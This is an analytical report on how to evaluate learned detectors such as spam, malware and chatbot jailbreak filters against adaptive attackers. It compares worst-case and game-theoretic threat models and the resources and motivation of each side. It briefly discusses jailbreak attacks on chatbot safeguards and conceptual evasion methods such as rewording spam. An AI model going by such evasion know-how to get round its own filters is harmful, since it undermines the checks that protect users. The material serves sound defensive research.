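# Relative Resources and Motivation of Attackers and Defenders in Evaluating Learned Detectors

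## Learned detectors and the ways one side can have the advantage

A learned detector is a model trained on examples to flag unwanted inputs or behaviour. Mail providers use them against spam, security companies against malware, banks against fraud, social networks against fake accounts, and chatbot companies against requests for harmful help. In each case, someone wants the unwanted item to get through and will change it if that helps. Most machine learning involves no such adversary. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, repeat a joke whose point is that a well-known collection of Reuters news stories, often used to test text classifiers, does not try to evade them.

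If a detector catches 99% of the attacks in a test, the significance of that result depends on how hard the attacker tried and with what resources. It would be remarkable if the attacks came from a team of specialists who had a copy of the detector, a month to work and plenty of computing power, but not if they came from a folder of last year's spam, which nobody wrote to evade that detector. Whoever runs the test has to make assumptions about the two sides, and two conventions dominate. Security researchers usually test against an attacker who knows the detector, acts after it is in place and has ample computing power. A number of game-theoretic models instead give attacker and defender comparable means and let neither see what the other has chosen. Which convention suits a given detector depends partly on which side has more resources and which has more reason to use them.

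### From training examples to a verdict

A spam filter is a good example of how a learned detector works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) divides the life of a predictive model into a training stage and a deployment stage. In training, the mail provider gives a learning algorithm a large set of emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. SpamBayes, an early filter that *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes, learns a spam score for each word from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. In deployment, the filter assigns a single number to each new, unlabelled message.

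The operator turns that number into a decision by choosing a threshold. In the example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, the model gives each email a probability of being spam, between 0 and 1, and mail that scores above the threshold goes to the spam folder. If one email scores 0.99 and another scores 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. A false positive is a legitimate email in the spam folder, and a false negative is a spam email in the inbox. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more spam through, and lowering it does the reverse.

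Users mind losing a job offer to the spam folder more than seeing an advertisement in the inbox, so an email provider typically decides first how many legitimate messages it will accept misfiling. It sets the filter's threshold to stay within that limit, and the threshold determines how much spam the filter catches. A catch rate therefore means very little without the false-positive rate, since a filter that flags every message catches 100% of spam.

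The limit bites hardest where attacks are rare. Write p for the share of events that are attacks, D for the share of attacks that the detector flags, and F for the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of the other events will flag 100 attacks and 9,999 harmless events out of a million, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. To make half the alarms real, the defender needs a false-positive rate near one in 10,000. Cárdenas and Baras give this as a main reason why operators of intrusion detectors, which watch computer networks for break-ins, struggle with systems whose error rates seemed small. Spam is far more common than attacks in this example, and the pressure to avoid false positives in spam filtering comes mostly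 from the harm from each legitimate email lost.

The attacker has an advantage because the defender must let through anything that looks enough like legitimate traffic, and the attacker can disguise items to look that way. For example, a spam email that closely resembles an invoice will get through if the provider cannot block it without also blocking real invoices. However, the disguised item must still do its job, which limits how much the attacker can change it. If an advertisement for counterfeit watches no longer mentions watches, it will pass the filter but won't sell any.

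### Evasion and how evaluators measure it

Evasion means changing an input or behaviour so that the detector misses it while it still serves the attacker's purpose. The spammer in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) evades by changing how often particular words appear. Evasion happens in deployment, after the model is trained, but attackers can also interfere with training, which is called poisoning. For example, they might send mail full of ordinary dictionary words so that a filter later trained on it treats those words as signs of spam.

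A static test measures a detector on a fixed set of attacks made without regard to it, while an adaptive attack is designed against that particular detector. Results from the two can differ widely. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up even one failure, so random testing can hardly tell this system from one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure may well find it, and can then use it again. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard success against non-adaptive attacks as necessary for a defence but of very limited value as evidence.

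Researchers specify what an adaptive attacker may do in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An attacker with white-box access knows the whole system, including the model's internal parameters, and can compute which small changes to an input lower its score fastest. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs, called queries, and observe the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as knowing the type of model but not its parameters.

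Black-box attackers can have different levels of access. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish an attacker who sees the model's numerical scores from one who sees only its final output. A spammer who sees the score drop from 0.98 to 0.96 after rewording a message learns that the change helped, but one who sees only the verdict "spam" both times does not. An attacker who sees only verdicts can still adapt by sending variants and keeping the ones that get through, so an attack can be adaptive without being white-box.

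The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, and the term hides an ambiguity. It may mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that the attacker eventually achieves. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that for chatbots the published figure usually refers to goals, and that researchers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

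1 − (1 − q)^K.

A detector that stops 99% of attempts has q = 0.01. Against the same detector, an attacker succeeds 1% of the time with one try, 63% with 100 tries, and 98% with 400. The formula assumes that the tries are independent. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same message, a spammer gains nothing by resending it, so extra tries help only if the spammer varies the text or the system has some randomness in it.

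The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. This is easy with spam, because the message either reached the inbox or did not. With a chatbot, the evaluator needs a judge, often another model, to decide whether an answer was harmful, and the judge can be wrong. If half of all attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate will be 60% rather than 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such errors can differ between systems, which would make two equally vulnerable systems appear unequal.

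### Resources, motivation, knowledge and the second move

When people say that attackers "have the advantage", they may mean any of four things. One side may have more resources (computing power, data, skilled labour, money, accounts and queries to the detector). It may have more motivation, in that it values winning more and so will commit a larger share of its resources. It may know more about the other side. Or it may move second, choosing its action after the other side has committed to one. Security certification already separates some of these. When evaluators find a vulnerability under Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, they report separately the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs to exploit it.

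Suppose a small gang sells counterfeit watches by email and a large mail provider wants to stop it. The provider has far more data, since it handles mail from millions of senders and its users report spam. It also has far more computing power, but its filter has to run on every message, nearly all of them harmless, so it can use only a little computation on each. The gang can spend a whole afternoon on one template. It may even have more labour on this one problem, if three people rewrite messages all day while the provider's engineers have a hundred other campaigns to deal with. Which side has more resources therefore depends on the resource, and on whether one counts the total or only the amount devoted to this problem.

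Motivation can give the advantage to the side with fewer resources. If the gang owns $10,000 and will spend all of it, while the provider owns billions but would pay no more than $5,000 to stop this campaign, the gang outspends the provider. Cárdenas and Baras note that what a spammer gains from a delivered email may differ from what the filter's operator loses. The provider can also be the more motivated side. If it fears losing customers over spam in general, it may invest heavily in a filter that stops this gang along with other spammers, while the gang can simply try another provider's customers if the filter becomes a nuisance. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, treat security as a matter of economics for both parties. A defence is meant to raise the attacker's costs, and it has costs of its own. The attack cost measures the attacker's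 side, as the computing power, time or money an attacker must spend to reach a stated success rate.

The gang can learn about the filter by opening accounts with the provider, sending itself test messages and seeing which ones land in the inbox. The provider has no equivalent way to try out next week's spam. But the gang does not see the filter's parameters or training data, and it may learn less from the verdicts than one would expect, because a spammer blocked by a platform with several layers of defence typically cannot tell which layer was responsible, as Apruzzese and colleagues observe. Researchers disagree about how far a defender may count on such ignorance. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. By that standard, a defender may rely on keeping a password-like random key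 secret, but not the general design of the filter.

The gang seems to move second, because the filter is already running when the gang writes its message. But the provider can retrain the filter tonight on what arrived today, which makes the provider the second mover with respect to today's campaign. Which side gets to respond depends largely on speed. A two-hour campaign ends before the provider can retrain the filter, while a month-long campaign has to get past several versions. Moving second also gives no advantage to a side that can't see the earlier move. Game theorists treat two choices as simultaneous whenever neither player knows the other's, even if one was made first.

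An attacker can use one of the four advantages to gain another. An attacker with money can buy accounts, use them to query the filter, and learn about it from the results, but only a motivated attacker will bother. An evaluator who grants the attacker all four advantages is still making four assumptions, and each needs its own evidence.

### Some terms from game theory

Game theory describes such contests by listing the players, the actions open to each (their strategies) and what each receives for every combination of actions (the payoffs). A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Spam filtering is not quite zero-sum, because a misfiled job offer hurts the provider without benefiting the spammer. Many analysts assume a zero-sum game anyway. Cárdenas and Baras explain that if the evaluator assumes the attacker wants only to make the detector's score as bad as possible,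 an attacker with the same capabilities but a different aim cannot make it worse than the evaluation predicted. The drawback is that the evaluation is pessimistic, since real attackers may do less damage than it predicts.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The strategies are often mixed, meaning that each side chooses among its actions at random with set probabilities. Cárdenas and Baras give an example in which the operator of a poor intrusion detector ignores its alarms one time in five and otherwise acts on them, which keeps the error rate the same however often the attacker strikes. For a learned detector, mixing means drawing at random from several classifiers. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) links this to a single randomised classifier, which flags each possible input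 with some probability between 0 and 1. The attacker may then know the probabilities and still not know whether the next message will be flagged.

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first and the other sees that commitment before choosing its own. With detectors, the defender usually moves first by deploying a filter. If the first mover commits to a mixed strategy, the second mover sees the probabilities but not which action was drawn.

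In a symmetric model of a detector and its attacker, both sides have comparable means and information and neither sees the other's choice first, though their payoffs may differ. This is looser than the definition in formal game theory, where a game is symmetric only if the players could swap places without changing the payoffs. No contest between a spammer and a spam filter meets that definition, because the two have different moves. The counterpart of the symmetric model is the worst-case attacker, who knows the detector, moves second and has no artificial limit on computing power. Neither term specifies motivation. A worst-case attacker has the means to keep trying for as long as it takes, and the evaluator normally just assumes that the attacker is willing to do so.

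## What researchers and practitioners assume about attackers and defenders

The assumption of a worst-case attacker is much older than machine learning. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, adopted the same assumption in 1949 because it is pessimistic, and therefore safe, and because it is realistic in the long run, since somebody will eventually find out how the system works. He asked separately whether a cipher could withstand an enemy with unlimited time and labour and, if not, how much work it would take to break.

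### From ciphers to chatbots

Modern cryptographers assume generous limits on the attacker's computing power. Nasr and colleagues explain that cryptographers typically define security against every attacker who satisfies some computational assumption, for example that the attack runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length). Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key, so a designer can make that search infeasible with little extra effort, whereas a spam filter usually has no comparable setting.

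Early work on machine learning security focused more on kinds of attack than on the attacker's strength. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks by whether they interfere with training, whether they target particular inputs, and whether they let harmful items through or make the system block harmless ones. Biggio and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, then tested classifiers, including a detector of malicious PDF files, against two attackers. One had perfect knowledge of the classifier, and the other had to train a substitute on similar data. By 2019, Carlini and colleagues were recommending in their guidelines that evaluations assume by default that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. They also argued that worst-case testing is useful even without an attacker, because a system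 that withstands the worst input should also withstand rare inputs that occur by accident.

Nasr and colleagues extend this to computing power. They give the attacker a large amount of it because they want to know whether a defence works, and they state that they are not studying how hard it is to break. They make an exception for defences that, like good ciphers, would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver. They do not count a defence as secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

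This threshold makes sense for ciphers but is awkward for detectors. Suppose the cluster has eight processors that rent for $3 an hour each, so a day's attack costs $576. A thief who expects $50,000 from one fraudulent transfer would pay that, but a spammer whose template earns $200 before the provider blocks it would not. The detector fails the test in both cases, although it would probably stop the spammer.

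Many evaluators do not apply the worst-case standard that security researchers recommend, so published success rates often don't reflect a worst-case attacker. Nasr and colleagues complain that people who test defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to give help it should refuse) usually reuse a fixed list of old prompts, or run a general-purpose attack on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. They consider this worse than the practice in image-classifier research a decade earlier.

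### A claim about the world or a rule for testing

Shannon's two reasons correspond to two readings of the worst-case assumption. It can be a factual claim that real attackers know the system and have more resources than the defender. Or it can be a testing rule that nobody should call a detector secure until it has survived a strong attacker, whichever side is stronger in practice.

Evidence that most attackers are poor, lazy or ignorant counts against the factual claim but not against the testing rule. However, when a detector fails a test under that rule, the evaluator learns that an attacker with enough resources can evade it, but still doesn't know whether anyone will try.

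Nasr and colleagues clearly state a testing rule that Apruzzese and colleagues, the best-known critics of unrealistic threat models, accept for research. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to assume attackers who have perfect knowledge and can break any system. They object to applying the rule to companies, which have to pay for security evaluations and reasonably put common threats first.

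For the factual claim, we have to look at writing about cybersecurity more broadly. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) argue that the most capable AI systems will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because attackers can repurpose defensive tools. A program that finds flaws for an owner to fix will also find them for an attacker. But defenders can repurpose attackers' tools too, so this alone doesn't explain the advantage. Delay seems to be the best explanation in their paper. An attacker can use a flaw immediately, whereas the owner must test and install a repair, which takes hospitals 471 days on average. I would be cautious about applying this to detectors, since a mail provider can retrain a filter without waiting for its customers to install anything.

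Hardly any of these texts treat motivation separately from resources. A threat model includes the attacker's goal, such as getting a message into the inbox, but not how much the message is worth to the sender, so it can't be used to estimate when the sender would give up. Even Apruzzese and colleagues conflate the two when they suggest that researchers describe a government attacker as "backed by an entire country, and which is hence willing to invest" heavily. The "hence" is a mistake, because a country can have enormous resources and no interest in a particular spam filter.

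Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, come closer to separating attackers' resources from their motivation. They say governments are at special risk because hostile states have the resources to try many kinds of attack at once, and banks because a successful attack pays so well.

### Objections to the worst-case attacker

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that the usual laboratory attacker is unrealistic, with more knowledge than most real attackers but much less freedom. In much of the research the paper criticises, the attacker must fool an image classifier with changes too small for a person to notice. Real attackers rarely face that restriction. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. Malware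 authors can change as many bytes of a program file as the program can tolerate, since no person inspects them before it runs. The research's findings of failure still hold, because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will hardly do better against large ones, but a classifier that withstands tiny changes may still fail against an attacker who ignores the restriction.

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticise papers that assume the attacker knows everything about the detector or can try any number of variants unnoticed. An intrusion detector is among the best-protected machines on a network, and an attacker who can read its parameters has already beaten the defences around it. They worry that defenders will spend money defending against unrealistic attacks while neglecting real ones,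 or will conclude that learned detectors are useless.

However, whether full knowledge is realistic depends mainly on where the detector runs. Antivirus products are much easier to access because companies sell them to anyone, and an attacker can take a copy apart on their own computer. Raff and colleagues, who consider full-knowledge attacks impractical in most businesses, make an exception for this case. They describe how people reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance, found the text strings it treated as signs of a harmless file, and added them to malware.

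It is also unclear how much an attacker loses without full knowledge. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks on image classifiers succeeded at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge, against 100% with full knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a study by Song and Mittal that found a much smaller gap than earlier estimates, but that study was about working out whose data a model was trained on rather than evading a model. I give more weight to the first result here, though it comes from one setting and the attacker could presumably have tried again.

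Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the research literature to see how often it considers such practical matters. They went through the 2019, 2020 and 2021 proceedings of the four leading computer security conferences, which contained 1,549 papers, and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Two authors read each paper independently and compared notes. The results include the following:

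- 89% of the papers considered only deep learning, although many companies use simpler models.
- 63% ran their experiments on images, and only 5% looked at malware, phishing or intrusion detection.
- 20% experimented on a real system.
- 27% did not mention cost or economics at all.

The 5% figure is about four papers, so little of this literature concerns detectors of the kind discussed here. Many more papers (57%) tried to measure the resources an attack or defence needs, but they often left out human time and expertise. The same term could also describe attackers with quite different resources. In one paper a "black-box" attacker had no similar data to train on, while in another the attacker had ready-trained models for the same task.

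As a remedy, Apruzzese and colleagues propose a cost-driven threat model. The designer first compares what an attacker would gain with what the attack would cost, to estimate roughly how likely the attack is. Combining that likelihood with the damage gives the risk, and the designer adds a countermeasure only if the risk justifies its cost. I think the best reply came from an anonymous reviewer of their paper, who wrote that it is reasonable to design for attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on a defence that works only because the attacker doesn't know what it is. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed with the distinction, and answered that a defence against a likely attacker with limited knowledge still deserves publication.

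Raff and colleagues put the cost argument into a formula. A robust model, meaning one trained to resist evasion, is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Write A for the accuracy of the ordinary model, z for the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p for the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

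z = pA.

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the company should accept a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. But a successful attack may cost much more than an ordinary error. If it costs k times as much, the same reasoning gives

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp),

and for k = 10 the acceptable loss rises to about 8.7 points. Training costs push the other way, since robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

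This calculation treats p as fixed, but a company that keeps a fragile model because it finds few attacks today may attract more once people learn the model is fragile. Raff and colleagues also don't measure p, and for evasion with full knowledge they set it at about zero on their own judgement. Their advice is sound for a company that nobody has much reason to attack, but spam filters and fraud detectors exist to stop people who attack constantly.

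A simpler objection is that a large organisation often has more computing power and expertise than its attackers. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 Twitter exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. He bet that if someone used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours, in a way that forced the attacker to rewrite the attack tool. Biggio replied that it depends, because the changes these attacks make to a program file are legitimate. Neither tested it. The bet also concerns attacks at scale, and a company that can block a mass campaign within hours may still fail to stop an intruder who needs to get only one file through once.

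### How motivated defenders are

Experts are of little use if nobody assigns them to the problem, and surveys suggest that many companies don't. Most of the 28 companies that Kumar and colleagues surveyed in 2020 did not know how to respond to attacks on their models, and Raff and colleagues report that only six of them were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Apruzzese and colleagues use "Why do so?" to sum up the prevailing answer when Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures in 2022.

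For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each. They recruited mostly through the freelancing site Upwork and did not mention security, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning models. Only one had put a defence in place, only one had tested a model for weaknesses to such attacks before release, and none monitored a running model for attacks.

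Some participants lacked knowledge of attacks. One, whose company offered its models to customers through an interface, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to fool a model, although sending inputs through the interface can be enough. Others described a lack of motivation or money. Managers set short deadlines that left no time for security. A participant who worked on military intelligence, where attacks were common, estimated that adequate defence would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Another said that a bank would not accept any loss of accuracy, because that would lose it money. In several companies nobody was responsible for protecting the models, and participants assumed that the security team, which they had never worked with, would do it.

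These interviews are good evidence of why companies neglect the problem, but they are weak evidence of how many do, because Mink and colleagues say their sample may not represent the profession. The interviews are also limited as evidence about learned detectors. The participants mostly worked on things like sales forecasts, product recommendations and document classification, and none listed a spam, malware or fraud detector. People who run such detectors deal with adversaries every day. Berlin's team at Sophos was well aware of attacks on learned models but ranked them below other threats because plenty of simpler attacks already got through.

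A defender may also have little to lose. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a company that sells a malware detector to a customer. If an attacker gets ransomware past the detector and the customer pays the ransom, the attacker gains exactly what the customer loses. The seller has a reputation to protect but otherwise loses very little, because the contract usually protects it. If the customer refuses to pay, the seller may even earn a fee for helping to recover the files. The side that builds a detector and the side that suffers from its failures can therefore have quite different motivation, so an evaluator who writes "the defender" has to decide which one they mean.

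### Counting research on attack and defence

Counts of published papers give another rough indication of effort. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 "systematisation of knowledge" surveys by their main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper. Zhang could also compute this ratio for 15 of 21 other surveys, where the mean was 2.15.

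The figure of 1.24 depends heavily on which subjects are in the sample. One paper, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while another, on certified robustness (mathematical guarantees that small changes cannot alter a model's output), cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting duplicates, the 16 papers together cite 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper. This ratio falls to 1.10 without the paper on black-box attacks, and rises to 1.92 if the paper on certified robustness is left out instead. The paper closest to this report's subject, a review of filters that protect chatbots from jailbreaks, cites more defences (58) than attacks (35).

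The mean of 2.15 exaggerates the imbalance, because averaging ratios gives extra weight to the attack-heavy surveys. If one survey cites four attacks per defence and another cites four defences per attack, the literature is balanced, but the mean ratio is 2.125. Adding up the papers in Zhang's 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.68. There still seems to be more published work on attacks, particularly at security conferences. The review by Apruzzese and colleagues also includes more attack papers (64) than defence papers (24).

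Researchers who publish attacks are mostly trying to help defenders, so their work belongs on the defending side, if on either, and the larger number of attack papers does not show that attackers put in more work than defenders. Zhang attributes the imbalance more to the standard of proof. To publish an attack, a researcher needs to break one system once, while a defence is supposed to hold against every attack a reviewer can think of. If Zhang is right, this testing rule produces part of the imbalance by making defence papers harder to write and easier to refute. Zhang also acknowledges that an attack-heavy literature may be reasonable while researchers are still discovering how systems fail, though the gap widened as the field grew.

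Citation counts also miss the work that matters most for a deployed detector, because companies keep many of their defences secret and criminals don't publish. The interviews have the same gap, since they included only defenders. A data scientist who has never seen an attack may work for a company that nobody attacks, or for one that doesn't look for attacks.

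## Game models: moving at the same time and moving second

A worst-case attacker moves second, after seeing the defender's choice. In a symmetric model, both sides choose without seeing what the other has chosen. A game with two attacks shows how much an attacker can gain from moving second, and why that gain sometimes disappears.

### A filter with two tunings

Suppose spammers can disguise their messages in two ways, attack A and attack B, and the provider can tune its filter against either one. The filter then catches these shares of the attacks:

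| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned against A | 90% | 20% |
| Tuned against B | 40% | 70% |

The two tunings misfile the same number of legitimate messages, and the two attacks cost the same to send. The provider wants to catch as many attacks as possible and the spammer wants as few caught as possible, so the game is zero-sum.

A static test favours tuning against A. If 80% of past attacks were A, tuning against A would have caught 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of them, and tuning against B only 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%. But a spammer who knows that the filter is tuned against A will send only B, and the filter will catch only 20% of attacks. If the filter is tuned against B, the spammer will send only A, and the filter will catch 40%, so tuning against B is better when the spammer adapts.

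The provider can do better than 40% by choosing at random. Let q be the probability of tuning against A. The filter then catches 90q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 50q percent of A, and 20q + 70(1 − q) = 70 − 50q percent of B. Raising q increases the first rate and lowers the second, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at q = 0.3. The filter then catches 55% of either attack.

The spammer has a matching strategy, which is to send each attack half the time. If a share p of its messages are A, tuning against A catches 20 + 70p percent of all messages and tuning against B catches 70 − 30p percent. At p = 0.5 both catch 55%, so the provider catches 55% whichever attack it tunes against. Neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and game theorists call 55% the value of the game.

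### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has such a value if both sides may use mixed strategies. "Finite" means that each side has a limited number of actions to choose from. Write D(q, p) for the detection rate when the provider tunes against A with probability q and the spammer sends A with probability p. The minimax theorem says that

max over q of [min over p of D(q, p)] = min over p of [max over q of D(q, p)].

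On the left side of the equation, the provider commits to q and the spammer responds with the p that is worst for the provider. On the right, the spammer commits first and the provider responds. Both sides equal 55% here, so neither player is worse off for committing first. The provider could announce that it tunes against A 30% of the time, and the spammer would gain nothing from knowing this, because both attacks do equally well against that mixture.

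In a finite zero-sum game, telling the attacker everything about a well-chosen randomised detector, including its probabilities, makes the evaluation no harsher than having both sides choose at once, provided the attacker does not learn the outcome of each random draw. This narrows the gap between the worst-case attacker and the symmetric model.

### When the order of moves matters

The theorem doesn't apply if the provider has to pick one tuning and keep it. A provider that commits first catches 40%, by tuning against B. If the spammer has to commit first to a single attack, its best choice is B, and the provider retunes and catches 70%. Moving second is therefore worth 30 percentage points when neither side can randomise. Most detectors in the research literature are deterministic, so a worst-case attacker gains an advantage over them by moving second.

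The order of moves also matters if the attacker can see the random draws. A spammer who always knows the day's tuning will send B on the 30% of days when the filter is tuned against A, and A on the other 70%. Detection falls to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%, which is worse than the 40% the provider would get by always tuning against B instead of randomising.

A provider that draws once a day is likely to have this problem, because the spammer can send a few test messages each morning. Drawing again for every message prevents that but gives the spammer a reason to resend the same message. The provider can reduce this risk by computing each draw from a secret key and the text of the message, so that only a reworded message gets a new draw.

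If the game isn't zero-sum, moving first can even be an advantage. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, studied the kind of model that Los Angeles airport has used to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols. In one of their examples, a single guard has to cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, and the attacker has no interest in 3 or 4. The payoffs for the other two are as follows:

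| | Attacker, if guarded | Attacker, if unguarded | Defender, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Target 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −3 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the defender has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, so the guard always covers 1 and 2. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the defender instead publicly commits to covering targets 1 and 2 just under half the time, the attacker expects slightly more than 3.5 from either target. Target 1 is slightly better, so the attacker chooses it, and the defender gets about 9.5. Weaker protection draws the attacker to the target where an attack does the defender least harm, but only if the attacker sees the commitment and believes it.

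Korzhyk and colleagues also proved that this cannot happen if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. Every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is then also a Nash strategy, so a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching can safely use the Stackelberg strategy. A detector has something like the guard's freedom if it can stop flagging one kind of input without changing how it treats the rest, which a detector with a single adjustable threshold cannot do. The result often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as a spammer with several campaigns can.

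### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, were among the first to analyse spam filtering as a game. They start with a filter trained on undisguised mail. The spammer, who knows everything about this filter, finds the cheapest changes that would get each message past it, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. The provider then builds a new filter that allows for these changes. To judge a message, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that message.

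They tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message delivered and lost one unit for each word added. With the lowest of three penalties for misfiling legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the spammer changed them and all 481 after the spammer added words. The new filter missed 93 of the messages with added words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

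These results are far from an equilibrium. The spammer's changes were the best response to the old filter, and the provider knew exactly what those changes were. This is like stopping the two-tuning game, with detection at 70%, after the spammer has switched to B and the provider has responded by tuning against B.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for more rounds, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two values. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, and the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped those words, and the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate mail.

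The two-tuning game has a similar cycle if each side responds to the other's last move. Detection goes from 20% to 70%, 40%, 90% and back to 20%. The average detection rate depends on which side responds faster. If the spammer takes one day to switch attacks and the provider takes nine days to retune, the low rates last nine days each and the high rates one day each, for an average of 35%. If the provider takes one day and the spammer nine, the average is 75%. Models with one move per side, whether simultaneous or sequential, leave out response speed.

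Dalvi and colleagues did not compute an equilibrium, partly because there are too many possible detectors. Even five yes-or-no features allow 32 possible messages and 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, ways to label them as spam or legitimate. Equilibrium strategies also depend on the opponent playing optimally, an assumption Dalvi and colleagues called "highly unrealistic" for spam. They still assumed the spammer had perfect knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to that assumption and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it.

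*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) looks for an equilibrium in a model where an email provider and senders choose at the same time and their interests conflict without being exact opposites. The proof of its main theorem had a flaw, which *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2011) corrected. In the corrected version, the provider chooses the filter's weights and is penalised for large ones, while the senders choose how to change the mail and are penalised more the further it moves from the original. If both penalties are high enough, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which neither side randomises. Because every change is penalised, a spammer stops altering the mail part of the way, and the filter can settle on weights that match this compromise.

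A single equilibrium matters because the two sides choose without consulting each other. If there are two equilibria and each side prepares for a different one, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both.

Brückner and colleagues compared their equilibrium filters with ordinary ones on four collections of email. They used the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter flags, and is 1 for a perfect filter. On mail from an email provider, an ordinary filter scored 0.957 when the senders did nothing and 0.912 when they played their equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium filter scored 0.924 and 0.925, which is 0.033 lower against passive senders and 0.013 higher against active ones. If we average the scores, weighted by how often senders adapt, the equilibrium filter is better only when they adapt more than about 72% of the time. On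 a collection of mailing-list messages, it scored 0.003 lower against passive senders and 0.018 higher against active ones, so the threshold was about 14%.

In a more convincing test, Brückner and colleagues trained the filters on old mail and tested them on later mail, so the changes came from actual senders rather than from the model. In pairwise comparisons, one type of equilibrium filter did significantly better than its ordinary counterpart 65 times and significantly worse twice. It also beat a filter designed for a worst-case spammer who deletes up to 25 words, by 24 comparisons to 3. This is good evidence that the equilibrium filters cope well with change, but not that spammers play equilibrium strategies, because legitimate mail changes over the years too. The equilibrium filters took up to 150 times as long to train.

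### Should the model let the attacker see the detector?

The same research group also built a sequential model. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer have the filter move first and the spammer move second. Brückner and colleagues consider this model usually too pessimistic, since email providers and credit card companies don't publish full descriptions of their security measures. They recommend it when the attacker can get information about the filter before acting. If the provider can retrain on each attack, they prefer a repeated simultaneous game.

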